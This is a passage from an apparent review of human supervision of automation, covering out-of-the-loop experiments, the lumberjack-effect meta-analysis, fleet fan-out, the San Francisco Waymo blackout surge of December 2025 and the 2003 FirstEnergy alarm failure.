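Better diagnosis would solve part of the problem. An operator with good reason to trust a program can act on its advice without studying its explanation, and the AI now entering control rooms is far more capable than those early systems. But even a correct diagnosis takes time to read, and operators responsible for the decision will often want to check it. Woods and Patterson describe the early failures briefly and give no figures, so it is hard to know whether some of these systems were useful in some situations.

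### Why designers miss the problem

Woods and Patterson tried to explain why developers keep expecting new technology to help and keep being surprised by the trouble it causes. Their main explanation is that design methods overlook the shift from routine to exceptional situations. Escalating events are less common than routine ones, so a trial of a few weeks may not include one. When one does occur, developers can dismiss it as an exception.

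The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised during design that too many alarms could be dangerous but never resolved the problem. The firm had also never systematically evaluated how well the control room would work in a serious accident.

The Commission suggested that designers may have concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, which happen too fast for operators to do much. The accident came from a small break that developed slowly and gave the operators a great deal to do. The physically worst accident is therefore not always the one that demands the most from people, and a company that prepares only for the physically worst may not be ready for the heaviest workload.

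Tests and drills can also be too familiar. Rankin and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Casner and others in which pilots dealt quickly with abnormal events that appeared as they did in training. When similar events appeared in a different context, the pilots failed to recognise them and recall the right response. A good result in a standard drill may therefore be a poor guide to how pilots would handle an emergency that starts differently. In *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, Paries and Somvang (2017) conclude that the more people train to follow fixed patterns in expected situations, the more an unexpected one may unsettle them.

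Users can also hide the problem, as the staff with the new cardiac monitor did. In a crisis, people may stop using a device altogether, as operators did with the expert systems. A developer who later reviews the incident may conclude that the device did no harm, when in fact nobody had time to use it.

Woods and Patterson recommend collecting real incidents, finding out what made them differ from textbook cases, and building those complications into tests. The A330 experiment was a test of this kind. The departure airport was the most convenient place to land, but storms were approaching, crosswinds were strong, and the airport would soon close. Other airports had better weather. The crew had to choose an airport while dealing with a failing engine and autothrust that worked only intermittently. A test of the engine failure alone would have left out most of that work.

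## Whether automation leaves people less able to take over

The A330 crews had to take over from faulty automation. This is harder for supervisors who are out of the loop, meaning that they have lost track of what the automation is doing or lost the skill to do its work themselves.

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe a Boeing 747 flying over the Pacific with one engine gradually failing. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, and the pilot didn't notice the failure. When it stopped compensating, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot steering by hand would probably have felt the aircraft pulling to one side much earlier. The incident alone can't confirm this, so researchers stage failures in simulators.

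### Staging a failure

In the usual experiment, groups of volunteers do a simulated task with different amounts of help from a computer. At some point, without warning, the computer stops helping or makes a mistake. The researchers then measure how quickly people notice, whether they work out what is wrong, and how well they do the task by hand. Everyone faces the same failure, so any difference between the groups should come from what they were doing before it.

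Many of these experiments also measure situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A common method is to freeze the simulation at a random moment and ask the participant questions about it.

*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes a well-known early experiment in which people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. The researchers varied how much control people kept while the system was working. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, and how much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely happened because people had gone from actively working on the problem to passively following the computer's work.

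Kaber and Endsley split control more finely, into four jobs: watching the situation, coming up with options, choosing one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by whether the person, the computer or both did each job. Thirty students played a simple game in which coloured boxes drifted towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students got rewards for clearing boxes and penalties for those that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to clear them all, so the students needed a strategy.

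Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer handed the whole game to the student three times, at random intervals, for one minute each. The other two trials stopped three times for questions about situation awareness. The one-minute periods are a good test of manual performance but a weaker test of whether people notice a failure, because the computer handed over the whole task at once.

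While the computer was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and chose for themselves and the computer helped carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer both came up with options, possibly because this overloaded them. An assistant's suggestions give people more to read and compare, as operators found with the expert systems of the 1980s. But students playing entirely by hand let the most boxes reach the centre, so automation clearly helped as long as it worked.

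### Eighteen experiments together

Single experiments gave conflicting results, and many were too small to settle much. In 2014, researchers combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the resulting pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation.

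To compare such different experiments, the researchers ranked the systems within each one, with working by hand ranked lowest. A system ranked higher if it did more of a given job, or if it also did a later job in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that recommends a treatment therefore ranks above one that only diagnoses the patient.

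They then calculated how closely each result followed this ranking. The correlation is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if it has no consistent direction.

| What the experiments measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
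| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance on the task by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks after the automation failed | 3 | 0 |

More automation tended to improve results while it worked and to worsen them after it failed. The evidence for the second effect is weaker. Of the nine studies that tested people after a failure, five found that they did worse with more automation, three found no relation, and one found that they did better. Workload ratings fell with more automation in six studies, rose in two, and showed no relation in the other four.

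The correlations show how consistent an effect is but not how large. A delay of half a second and a delay of half a minute could produce the same ranking. The researchers also treated two systems as tied whenever a study found no statistically significant difference, so the analysis may have missed some real effects in small studies. Another weakness is that students took part in 14 of the 18 studies, and only three used experts.

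### Advice and decisions

Automation seems to harm later performance most once it starts choosing actions. Suppose a computer shows an air traffic controller which aircraft are on converging paths but leaves the controller to decide what to do. The controller still has to check the altitudes, imagine where each aircraft will be in a few minutes and pick one to move. If the display fails, the controller still remembers much of where the aircraft are and where they are heading. If the computer moves the aircraft itself, the controller can get through the day without working this out, and has to start from scratch after a failure.

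The meta-analysis gives this explanation some support. Six of the studies compared a system that only presented or analysed information with one that also chose actions. Across those six, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all studies. Judging by the figures for individual studies, however, only two of the six measured performance after a complete failure. Two studies are too few to establish a boundary, although the explanation is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found.

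If it is right, keeping people involved in some of the decisions would help them take over but give up some of the benefit of automation. The meta-analysis found no middle level that avoided this trade-off. NASA training slides suggest another way to reduce it, by making the automation transparent so that people can follow what it is doing. The meta-analysis could not confirm that better displays helped, but it had too few studies to rule this out.

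### A larger test in air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared automation that advises with automation that acts. They tested 204 students, many more than most earlier experiments did. The students managed a simulated sector of airspace, accepting arriving aircraft, handing over departing ones and preventing conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close together.

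Half of them had a computer that highlighted every pair of aircraft flying towards each other at the same altitude. These included pairs that would pass safely, so the student still had to judge which ones to separate. The other half had a computer that found the real conflicts and moved one aircraft out of the way. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. In both groups the computer dealt correctly with 24 and missed the same six, while the screen still showed that it was active.

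The students whose computer usually acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed than the students with the highlighting computer. They resolved about as many, so most of them evidently had the 12 seconds to spare. They also trusted their computer more. The students with the highlighting computer more often acted to separate aircraft that were not in conflict.

The delay matters more when time is short, because a late start raises the workload. A controller with 60 seconds of work and 70 seconds to do it in has a workload of 86%. Starting 12 seconds late leaves 58 seconds for the same work, which raises the workload to 103%.

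Griffiths and colleagues found that people responded more slowly after relying on a computer that acts than after relying on one that highlights. No group worked by hand throughout the main scenarios, so the study doesn't show whether either group did worse than people who never had a computer's help.

### Nuclear operators

Students who act as controllers for an afternoon are poor substitutes for people who have run a plant for ten years. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the available data were suitable for designing complex workplaces. They then tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

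Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that the crews did not perform worse after a failure when they had more automation. Their workload also did not change as expected, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

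The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped operators test the plant's pressure-relief equipment. The crews used it in a manual form and with three degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. Their most important objection was that a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer system kept working. When the system still works, more help from it could easily make a crew better at dealing with a stuck valve.

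They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given stage. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each arrangement, perhaps too few to detect a real difference. But when asked, the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these opinions little weight because performance had not suffered.

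The last objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of the whole lumberjack effect, but it matters less for the narrower question of whether people become worse at taking over. Comparing how the crews responded to the same failure under different degrees of automation is enough to answer that question.

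The objection about the valve is convincing, and it leaves the lumberjack effect neither confirmed nor refuted for professional crews. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is open. But the experiment is still useful evidence about emergencies. The shuttle leak and the rise in pressure after a pump stops both began in the equipment, and the computers may keep working throughout such emergencies. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that automation made crews worse at handling this kind of fault. A company planning for emergencies has to prepare for both equipment faults and computer failures, because the same operators may face either.

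### Losing track and losing skill

Failure experiments mostly test whether people have lost track of the situation. They can hardly test for a gradual loss of skill, since the participants have usually only just learned the task. The students in the air traffic experiment had a short training session and half an hour of manual practice before using the automation for an hour and a half. They had no long-established skill to lose, so they probably responded more slowly because of what they were paying attention to.

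Kaber and Endsley list the decay of manual skills as a consequence of being out of the loop, but their ten-minute trials were too short to measure it. The reports that Wiener and Curry collected from flight instructors, and Bainbridge's account of process operators, describe a loss that builds up over months or years.

Losing track of the situation and being out of practice need different remedies. Someone who has lost track may recover in a few minutes with a good display or a briefing from a colleague. Someone out of practice will do the work slowly or badly even if they understand the situation perfectly, and only more practice will help.

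An experiment could separate lost skill from losing track of the situation by testing operators' manual work before and after they use automation for some months. In some tests, the researchers would warn operators early enough to study the situation before taking over. If warned operators do worse than before, they have probably lost skill. If they do even worse without a warning, the extra loss probably comes from having lost track.

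Experiments on students could therefore exaggerate the problem, because students lack the deep knowledge that might help a professional recover from a surprise. But they could also understate it, because students haven't spent years letting a computer do the work.

### How busy people are after taking over

People can do worse after an automation failure without being overloaded. A student who overlooks a conflict because the computer usually catches such conflicts may have plenty of spare time. To find out whether taking over causes a peak in workload, researchers have to measure how busy people are in the minutes after the failure, and few have done so. Most of the workload results in the meta-analysis were measured while the automation was working properly.

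The three studies in the last row of the table came closest to testing for a peak in workload. Participants had other tasks to do alongside the one the computer handed back, so a heavy new burden should have made them do worse on those other tasks. None of the studies found that performance on the other tasks depended on the degree of automation. These results don't support a peak in workload, but three studies are too few to rule one out.

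Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, measured the performance and workload of six experienced pilots who had to keep a moving crosshair on target while managing fuel and watching gauges. The computer and the pilot took turns controlling the crosshair, in spells of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. In the first 15 seconds after getting control back, pilots were about as accurate after 60 seconds of automation as after 15. Over the whole of each manual spell, they were less accurate when the spells were long. Since the manual and automatic spells were always the same length, this drop in accuracy could come from steering for longer rather than from not steering beforehand.

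The pilots' ratings of time pressure and mental effort varied somewhat with the length of the spells, but with only six pilots the differences fell just short of statistical significance. Scallen and colleagues also worried about automation that switches itself on when a pilot is overloaded. It may reduce the pilot's workload so quickly that it hands control back almost at once, and the effort of taking over may then trigger it again. The pilot and the computer would keep passing control back and forth when the pilot had the least time for it.

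In a newer experiment, Stasch and Mack (*When automation fails*, 2025) gave 48 people a similar set of tasks, including steering a cursor, watching gauges, answering radio calls and managing fuel. The computer steered reliably, failed half the time, or left the steering to the person. People who took over from the failing computer did not clearly steer worse than those who steered throughout, and they noticed about as many changes on the gauges (averages of 5.06 and 4.77). Even this very unreliable automation does not seem to have made them perform worse.

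But these figures are averages over whole trials, including the periods when the computer was steering, so they could hide a difficult few seconds after each failure. Stasch and Mack also collected workload ratings, but only one for each set of five trials, so these could hide the same difficulty. And people who expect a failure half the time are unlikely to stop paying attention, whereas supervisors of reliable automation may go months without one.

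The experiment did show how taking over competes with other work. In some trials, Stasch and Mack told people to put steering first, and in others to treat all tasks equally. When people put steering first, they were slightly more accurate in the two seconds after a takeover, but they noticed fewer changes on the gauges (4.66 on average instead of 5.37) and answered fewer radio calls. In a real emergency, the neglected task might have revealed the next problem.

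Some direct evidence suggests that switching control itself takes effort. A dissertation on automation that adjusts to its operator, based on three experiments with 40 people each, found that workload stayed higher for a time after control passed between person and machine.

Griffiths and colleagues paused the simulation every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload from 1 to 10. When a student's rating before the failure was one point above that student's own average, the odds of resolving a conflict the computer then missed fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who normally resolved 80% of such conflicts would then resolve about 70%. This relation did not differ measurably between the two kinds of automation. Workload may not fully explain the drop, because heavier traffic could have made students busier and also made the conflicts harder to spot. An earlier study by the same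 group, with 102 students, did not find the relation.

In a ship simulator, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues had people steer a trading vessel along the Baltic coast, by hand or on autopilot, with a light or heavy workload. The autopilot and the heavy workload each reduced situation awareness, and the effects added up, so people were least aware when they were busy and the autopilot was steering. If the autopilot failed then, they would have the most catching up to do, and their other work would leave them little time for it.

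## Many automated units asking for help at once: the San Francisco blackout

The experiments on taking over mostly put one person in charge of one automated task. Many companies instead have one person look after a fleet of machines, because each machine needs help only now and then. This arrangement can fail in a shared-cause surge, when one event, such as a storm or a power cut, affects many machines and their requests for human help arrive at once. That can happen even when no machine has broken down and no supervisor has lost any skill.

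### How many units one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can look after "fan-out". Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, calculate it from how long a machine can run before it needs attention and how long a person takes to put it right:

Units per person = (time a unit can be left alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

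Suppose a delivery robot can run for 30 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 1 minute. After helping one robot, a person has 30 minutes to help 30 others, so one person can look after 31 robots. If the robots can run for only 2 minutes and each intervention takes 4, one person can look after 1.5 robots, so it takes two people to look after three.

The figure of 31 is an upper limit because it requires the person to be always busy, with each robot needing help just as the person finishes with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

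Cummings and Mitchell were mainly concerned with waiting. A machine may have to wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this wait to the time per intervention. With an average wait of 1 minute, the first example becomes 30 ÷ 2 + 1, and the answer drops from 31 to 16.

In an experiment on how much waiting matters, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones while the mission plan kept changing. In the busier sessions, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for attention lowered the predicted number one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how the computer helped. Most of the waiting happened because people had not noticed a problem. One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread the work. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected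 the drones, and long queues formed late in the session. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

Olsen and Wood had earlier proposed a simpler ratio, without the "+ 1", in *Fan-out*. They pointed out that each intervention should take longer as the number of robots grows, because the person has more robots to survey and has to recall what each one was doing. A calculation based on a small fleet will therefore be too optimistic for a large one. Engineers still use the ratio, and *FleetScape* (2026) describes researchers using it to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone pilots.

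### Why the requests have to be independent

Cummings and Mitchell state that their formula is for identical, independent vehicles, where one vehicle's need for help has no bearing on whether another needs it. If a parked van blocks one delivery robot, the other 30 carry on. The robots' requests for help come at different times over the half hour. A few overlap by chance, but the waits are usually short.

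A power cut that stops all 31 robots at once removes this advantage. If the person spends one minute on each robot, the last one waits 30 minutes and the average wait is 15. Both times in the formula are also likely to change, since a robot that gets going again may soon stop at the next obstacle, and the person may need longer to understand each problem. If a robot runs for only 2 minutes between stops and each stop takes 4 minutes of a person's time, the 31 robots need 21 people instead of one.

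An operator's average workload doesn't show whether many requests for help will arrive at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn tasks with occasional human help, estimates that ten robots would keep one operator busy for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages don't limit the number of simultaneous alerts or how long robots might wait. In the task with the highest figure, each robot needed about 42 seconds of help in every 1,365 seconds, so the operator would be idle more than two thirds of the time on average. Yet if all ten robots needed help at once, the last would wait more than six minutes.

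Sharing staff still makes sense on ordinary days. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) found that a remote support centre for driverless cars needed far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. But they also modelled requests that arrive in large batches, where the number of staff has to grow in proportion to the size of the batch. When requests are independent, chance peaks and lulls partly cancel out across a large fleet, so the company needs proportionally fewer spare people. When requests share a cause, they peak across the whole fleet at once, with no lulls to offset them.

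### The evening of 20 December 2025

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs cars with no driver on board. For remote assistance, its staff answer questions from the cars but do not drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants do not watch the cars continuously and that a car can reject their advice. Overlooked problems were the main source of delay in the drone experiment, but they are less likely here because the car itself requests help. The car may still have to wait for a free assistant.

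Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns crossing. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer, which usually comes quickly.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the day's events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests from the cars rose far above normal, and the assistants took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at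 about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or sending them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

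The 1,593 stops are a poor measure of the surge. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo cautioned that only an expert review of each stop could confirm that the car had needed help. It also said that not all the stops involved dark signals. Some cars may have been stuck in traffic or waiting behind another stopped vehicle. Without a figure for an ordinary Saturday, we cannot tell how many of the stops the blackout caused.

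The count could also understate the disruption, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Better measures would be the number of confirmation requests per hour and how long each car waited for an answer, but Waymo's filing describes the surge without giving figures.

### Work that passed to police and fire crews

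Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that her department had made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) identifies the caller as a 911 dispatcher.

Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At 5:46 pm, nine minutes before Waymo suspended the service, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's chief executive about a car keeping a fire truck from a fire. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that he kept sending locations for the next three hours.

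It is unclear how many cars the crews moved by hand. Waymo knew of two cases, while Carroll said that crews moved many of the stalled cars. Crews who could not get through to Waymo may have moved a car without telling the company. In a filing on behalf of the city's emergency, fire and police departments, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) acknowledged that the city's records do not fully show the effect on emergency response.

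The accounts also differ on when the trouble began. Waymo dates the surge to about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. Carroll said the city had problems with the cars "almost immediately". She may have been counting from the evening, when much of the city was dark. But if she meant the afternoon, Waymo had much longer to react than its filing implies.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The delays would have made each other worse. A car that waits too long for a remote assistant may block a fire truck, and the crew or their dispatcher then has to call Waymo and wait in another queue. Woods and Patterson described this kind of escalation. The extra work fell partly on people outside the company, while police officers were already directing traffic by hand at dark junctions.

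The blackout was a case of clumsy automation for only some of these people. If all 829 cars had been ordinary taxis, they would have needed hundreds of drivers, so automation probably saved labour overall even that evening. But a taxi driver can usually move aside when a firefighter waves, without anyone calling a hotline. The driverless cars added to the crews' work in the crisis, though they may reduce it on ordinary days, since Waymo told the hearing that its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. If that figure is right, the crews' experience closely matches Wiener's pattern.

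The evidence does not include a comparison with human drivers during the blackout. Human drivers block fire trucks too, and Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the number of traffic lights that were out. But the city cannot easily plan for cars that only a distant company can move. Carroll said her crews had become "a default roadside assistance", which she considered untenable. Waymo's representatives accepted that crews should be free to concentrate on emergencies.

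### What the staffing figure can show

In February 2026, Waymo said that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but this ratio is not enough evidence to conclude that Waymo had too few people on the night of the blackout.

The figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles date from two months after the blackout. In December the fleet was smaller, at just over 2,500 vehicles according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, and Waymo may have had more or fewer agents on duty. The 70 agents also cover every city where Waymo operates, and they include a team for more complex tasks, such as dealing with emergency crews and the aftermath of collisions. Some of the 3,000 vehicles are off the road at any given time.

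Even an exact ratio of cars to agents for that evening would not show whether the agents were overloaded, because that also depends on how often the cars ask for help. If an agent takes 30 seconds per request, 43 cars that each ask once every 21.5 minutes fill all of the agent's time. If each car asks once every three hours, they fill only about 12% of it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that he asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer.

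It would be more useful to know how many extra people Waymo could have called in, and how fast. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, concluded that the company needed to be able to expand its workforce greatly in an emergency. Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity.

### Failed automation, a cautious rule or poor management?

The cars could cross dark junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the blackout, says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops of two minutes or more had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop. The driving software therefore seems to have coped with most of the junctions, although we can't tell from these figures how smoothly it did so.

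Waymo says the confirmation rule was out of date. The company had introduced it as a precaution when the service was new, and it had worked in smaller outages. When one signal fails, a few cars request confirmation and an assistant soon answers. But when a third of the city loses power, hundreds of cars request it, and each may do so again at the next junction. The rule caused few problems on ordinary days, so Waymo had little reason to revisit it as the fleet grew.

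Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems.

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of drone operators and now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the purpose of remote operations is to have people available when the system does not respond as it should. She wanted the federal government to regulate these operations and make sure that companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Koopman's remedy instead reduces the number of cars that need help. Both wanted companies with large fleets to meet extra requirements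 before getting a permit.

Suspending the service earlier would probably have helped, but requests for help would not have ended immediately, since the cars still on the road would have had to park or drive home, possibly through the same dark junctions. Waymo told the hearing that it had not stopped at once because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had been too optimistic. These are understandable reasons for finishing trips, but weaker ones for accepting new passengers.

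Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised other possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. One is that the cars lost their wireless connection, in which case extra assistants would not have helped. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, which makes this plausible. But Waymo received an unusually large number of requests, so many of the cars must have been able to reach it. Lost connections may have made the delays worse, but they probably don't fully explain them.

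Smith also suggested that Waymo might have handled the requests in a poor order. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car at the front of a jam could have released several behind it. A system that treats each request separately might answer the cars at the back first, which would not clear the road. Waymo later told the hearing that it had set up a form of triage for operational problems, which suggests that its earlier system could have been better.

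Another weakness was where the cars waited. A car stopped in the middle of a junction blocks other traffic almost at once, whereas one that has pulled over to the kerb can wait twenty minutes without doing much harm. The shortage of assistants would have mattered much less if more cars had been able to get out of the way by themselves.

The public evidence is consistent with a cautious rule that did not work when many cars followed it at once, and a slow response by management. "Failed automation" fairly describes the service as a whole, though it is a poor description of how the cars drove. The service depended on people answering promptly and had no adequate plan for when they could not.

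### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that managers can act sooner. It had also introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information about why the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. The company told the hearing that it had also increased training for the people who answer its emergency hotline. Mahmood compared the hold of more than 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said a new state law requires.

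Marking a blackout is a good remedy because it prevents much of the surge in requests. If it prevents nine out of ten requests, the rest need only a tenth of the staff time. But in each of the prevented requests, a person would have checked whether it was safe to cross. The loss of safety depends on how often the assistants caught a mistake, which Waymo has not made public. Assistants also made mistakes of their own. Senator Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An assistant hurrying through a backlog would probably make more such mistakes.

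The remedy also applies only to blackouts, but other events can stop several cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm on 18 November. These incidents show that the cars can still fail together, but they don't show that the remote assistants were overloaded again.

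Waymo did prepare for the flood. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the company tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 am. This is close to what Koopman had recommended, and with fewer cars on the road, fewer could get stuck. But this approach depends on a forecast. Koopman's example of a worse event was an earthquake, which would strike while the whole fleet was on the road.

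## AI in control rooms and operations centres

Waymo's remote assistants answered short questions from hundreds of separate cars. Control room operators instead watch one large system, such as a power grid, where a fault in one part can spread to the rest. Their employers are now adding AI, partly in the hope that it will take on work in an emergency, when operators have too much to do.

### What AI does there now

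Power companies have used machine learning for years to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. These forecasts add little work during an emergency because operators use them mainly to plan ahead. AI that advises operators on how to reroute power after a fault is more like the early diagnosis programs that operators ignored, and it seems to be mostly in trials.

Cloud companies, which rent out computers and software over the internet, already automate many repairs. Most of this automation follows rules that engineers wrote. Newer AI tools group alarms that probably share a cause, search records for that cause and propose a repair. Some can carry out repairs that engineers have approved in advance.

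AI has a larger role in security operations centres, where analysts look for intruders in an organisation's computers. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a shift towards AI agents that investigate unusual activity and write out their reasoning for an analyst to review. The reasoning arrives faster than anyone can read it. The paper's own system, for cyber defence on submarines, is only a proposal.

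Two well-documented failures of conventional automation give an indirect test of what might happen when such systems go wrong. Neither was an AI failure.

### The silent alarms of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, found that the blackout began in northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid.

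Just after 2:14 pm, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements, but it no longer alerted anyone when something was wrong, and FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn that the software had stalled. At 2:41 the main server failed and a backup took over automatically. The alarm software moved to the backup still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

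The system paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08. Their checks showed everything running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and the operators did not know that the alarms had stopped.

Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. A neighbouring power company had already phoned FirstEnergy's control room at 2:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and it called again at 3:19. The operator answered that there had been no alarms, so he saw no problem. An operator at a nuclear plant also phoned to report strange readings. At 3:42, someone in the control room finally told the computer staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating.

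From then on, the operators had to do the alarm software's work by hand, looking through many screens for abnormal readings without knowing which screens mattered. The control room also had no wall map of the grid. Screens normally refreshed in one to three seconds, but the Task Force found that this could take up to 59 seconds when both servers were down. At that speed, going through 20 screens takes almost 20 minutes. The servers were down again from 3:46 to 3:59 because the computer staff were trying to restart them to repair the alarms. This repair attempt probably slowed the operators just after they had realised they needed to look through the screens.

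A full restart would have fixed the alarms. The operators decided against it because they would have had even less information until it finished, and they already thought the grid was precarious. They sent staff to substations instead.

The regional coordinator, which oversaw several companies' grids, did receive alarms, but its staff missed them. Each alarm named a circuit breaker, and the staff had to look up which line the breaker belonged to. Around 3 pm, their software also listed several hundred problems that could follow if one more piece of equipment failed.

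The line whose loss set off the wider blackout failed at about 4:06. By then, FirstEnergy's operators had been unaware of the problem for 88 of the 112 minutes since the alarms stopped. The Task Force calculated that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 would have kept the line in service.

For most of the afternoon, FirstEnergy's operators had too little to do. They did not know that something was wrong, just as the crew near Miami did not notice their autopilot disengage. The blackout supports the claim that automation can leave people less able to take over. It is weaker evidence of overload, which could only have begun once the operators knew about the problem.

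The software was only part of the explanation. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry body for grid reliability, blamed decisions by people and organisations, such as the failure to keep trees away from the lines.

### The Amazon outage of 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a cloud company whose customers include banks, airlines and governments. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in northern Virginia. Many other AWS services depend on it, and the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. These details come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which gives the times of the main repairs but not how many engineers worked on them or how busy they were.

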